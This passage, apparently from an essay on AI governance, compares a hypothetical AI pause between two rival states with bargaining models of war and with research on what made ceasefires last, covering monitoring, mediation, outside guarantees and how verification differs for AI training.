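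Secrecy makes war more likely. Suppose a war would leave 0.8 of the prize, and a strong country would have a 90 percent chance of beating a weak one and an even chance against another strong one. A strong country can then expect 0.72 of the prize from fighting a weak opponent but only 0.4 from fighting a strong one. If it does not know which it faces, it prefers war to an equal split whenever it believes there is more than a 31 percent chance that the opponent is weak.

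Direct talks reduce this uncertainty, so a given dispute is less likely to end in war. But fear of war also deters countries from arming. If they expect talks to settle their disputes, arming becomes less risky and more of them do it. Meirowitz and colleagues find that, unless arms are very cheap or very expensive, this additional arming raises the overall risk of war by more than the talks reduce it.

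An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose only disputes between armed rivals lead to war, and talks cut the chance that such a dispute leads to war from 40 to 20 percent. If the share of all disputes that are between armed rivals rises from 20 to 50 percent at the same time, the overall chance that a dispute leads to war rises from 8 to 10 percent.

A mediator with no power to enforce a settlement, like the one Hörner, Morelli and Squintani compared with an arbitrator, makes both war and arming less common in the model than direct talks do. The mediator gets strong countries to accept less by sometimes concealing an opponent's weakness. A weak country then has little to gain from pretending to be strong, and so less to gain from arming.

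The result suggests a risk in an agency that mainly gives A and B a place to meet when things go wrong. If both expected it to prevent any dispute from becoming a war, each might feel safer building up its AI programme in secret. The result does not show whether inspections would have the same effect, because countries in the model always arm in secret, whereas inspectors would try to expose secret arming. Meirowitz and colleagues leave inspections to future research.

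Enforcement may also encourage recklessness. Meirowitz and colleagues cite evidence from Kuperman that expecting humanitarian military intervention has emboldened weaker groups to start conflicts with stronger opponents. A country that expected the agency to defend it might likewise take more risks with its rival.

### What helped ceasefires last

Because no AI pause exists to study, the best statistical evidence on agreements between enemies comes from ceasefires. In *Peace Time*, Fortna examines whether the terms of a ceasefire affect how long peace lasts. Her statistical analysis covers wars between states that ended between 1946 and 1997, and controls for other influences on peace, such as how decisively one side won, how deadly the war was and how strong the two sides were.

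Strong agreements markedly reduced the risk of another war. Helpful measures included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions that settled disputes. Joint commissions are close to monitoring, while outside guarantees are closer to enforcement. A demilitarised zone mainly keeps armies apart and gives each side more warning of an attack, much as a longer response window would in an AI pause.

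Fortna finds that states usually put more effort into peace in the most difficult cases. A simple comparison of strong and weak agreements would therefore tend to understate how much the strong ones help, just as it would understate the effect of inspectors who go where war is already likely. This finding counts against the sceptics' objection that enemies might sign strong agreements only when they already expect peace, in which case the terms would achieve nothing.

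Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that monitoring, rewards and penalties can make cooperation easier, but they found that ceasefires were more likely to fail if outsiders had pressed the two sides into them. One explanation is that both sides gradually learn from fighting who would win. If an outsider stops a war early, each side may still think it would do better by continuing to fight.

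Mediation can have a similar weakness. Kyle Beardsley's *Agreement without Peace?* (2008) found that mediation helped calm international crises in the short run but left the peace more fragile later. A mediator can use aid or threats to get an agreement, but its influence often fades while the agreement is still supposed to hold. In terms of the four outcomes, mediation may postpone some of the risk.

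The kind of pressure also seems to matter. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, studied outside pressure on ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Ceasefires broke down more often when outsiders had applied diplomatic pressure. Economic pressure had no effect in the long run, while peace lasted longer where outsiders had applied military pressure. The results held when she compared the most similar ceasefires with and without pressure, although unrecorded differences between them could still explain the results.

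The apparently contradictory findings on outside pressure may concern different kinds of pressure. Pressure to sign an agreement can produce terms that neither side wants to keep, while a lasting threat against whoever breaks the agreement gives both sides a reason to keep it. If this is right, other governments could do more for an AI pause by promising to respond to a breach than by pushing A and B into signing.

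Outsiders may also need to make sure that both sides are sincere. Danneman (2013), in *Committing to Bargain*, observes that a side can negotiate, especially during a ceasefire, just to gain time to build up its forces. He argues that capable third parties can reduce this problem by threatening to punish bad faith. A country could similarly use an AI pause to legally install more chips.

### How far ceasefires resemble an AI pause

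Countries that sign a ceasefire have just fought each other, so they know something about each other's strength and the harm war does. A and B would not have learned either from racing to build AI. They might therefore be more optimistic about fighting than former enemies are, and inspectors would have to supply information that a war would have revealed.

Ceasefire violations are also easier to see than violations of an AI agreement. An observer can watch soldiers cross a line, but a forbidden training run may look like permitted work from outside the data centre. Provisions that depend on quickly identifying who broke the agreement, such as outside guarantees, would therefore probably work less well for AI than they did for ceasefires.

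Many of the outsiders who guaranteed or pressed for ceasefires were much stronger than the countries that had been fighting. No outsider is much stronger than the United States or China, so Pechenkina's finding about military pressure is of little use for restraining either of them, though it may be relevant if both wanted to restrain a smaller country. The evidence on joint commissions is more applicable, since two rivals can run a commission together without a stronger state behind it.

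The balance of power also changes faster under an AI agreement than under a ceasefire. A demilitarised zone is as wide after ten years as on the first day, but A and B would have to keep tightening a limit on training to preserve its original protection. An AI agreement might therefore not last as long as a ceasefire with equally strong terms.

The studies of ceasefires count a return to war as failure, but an AI pause could fail without any fighting, if one side broke out of it and the other gave in, or if someone lost control of an AI system. When a ceasefire fails, the enemies can usually sign another, as Israel and its neighbours did several times. The two rivals in an AI pause might not have that chance if the first breakout was decisive.
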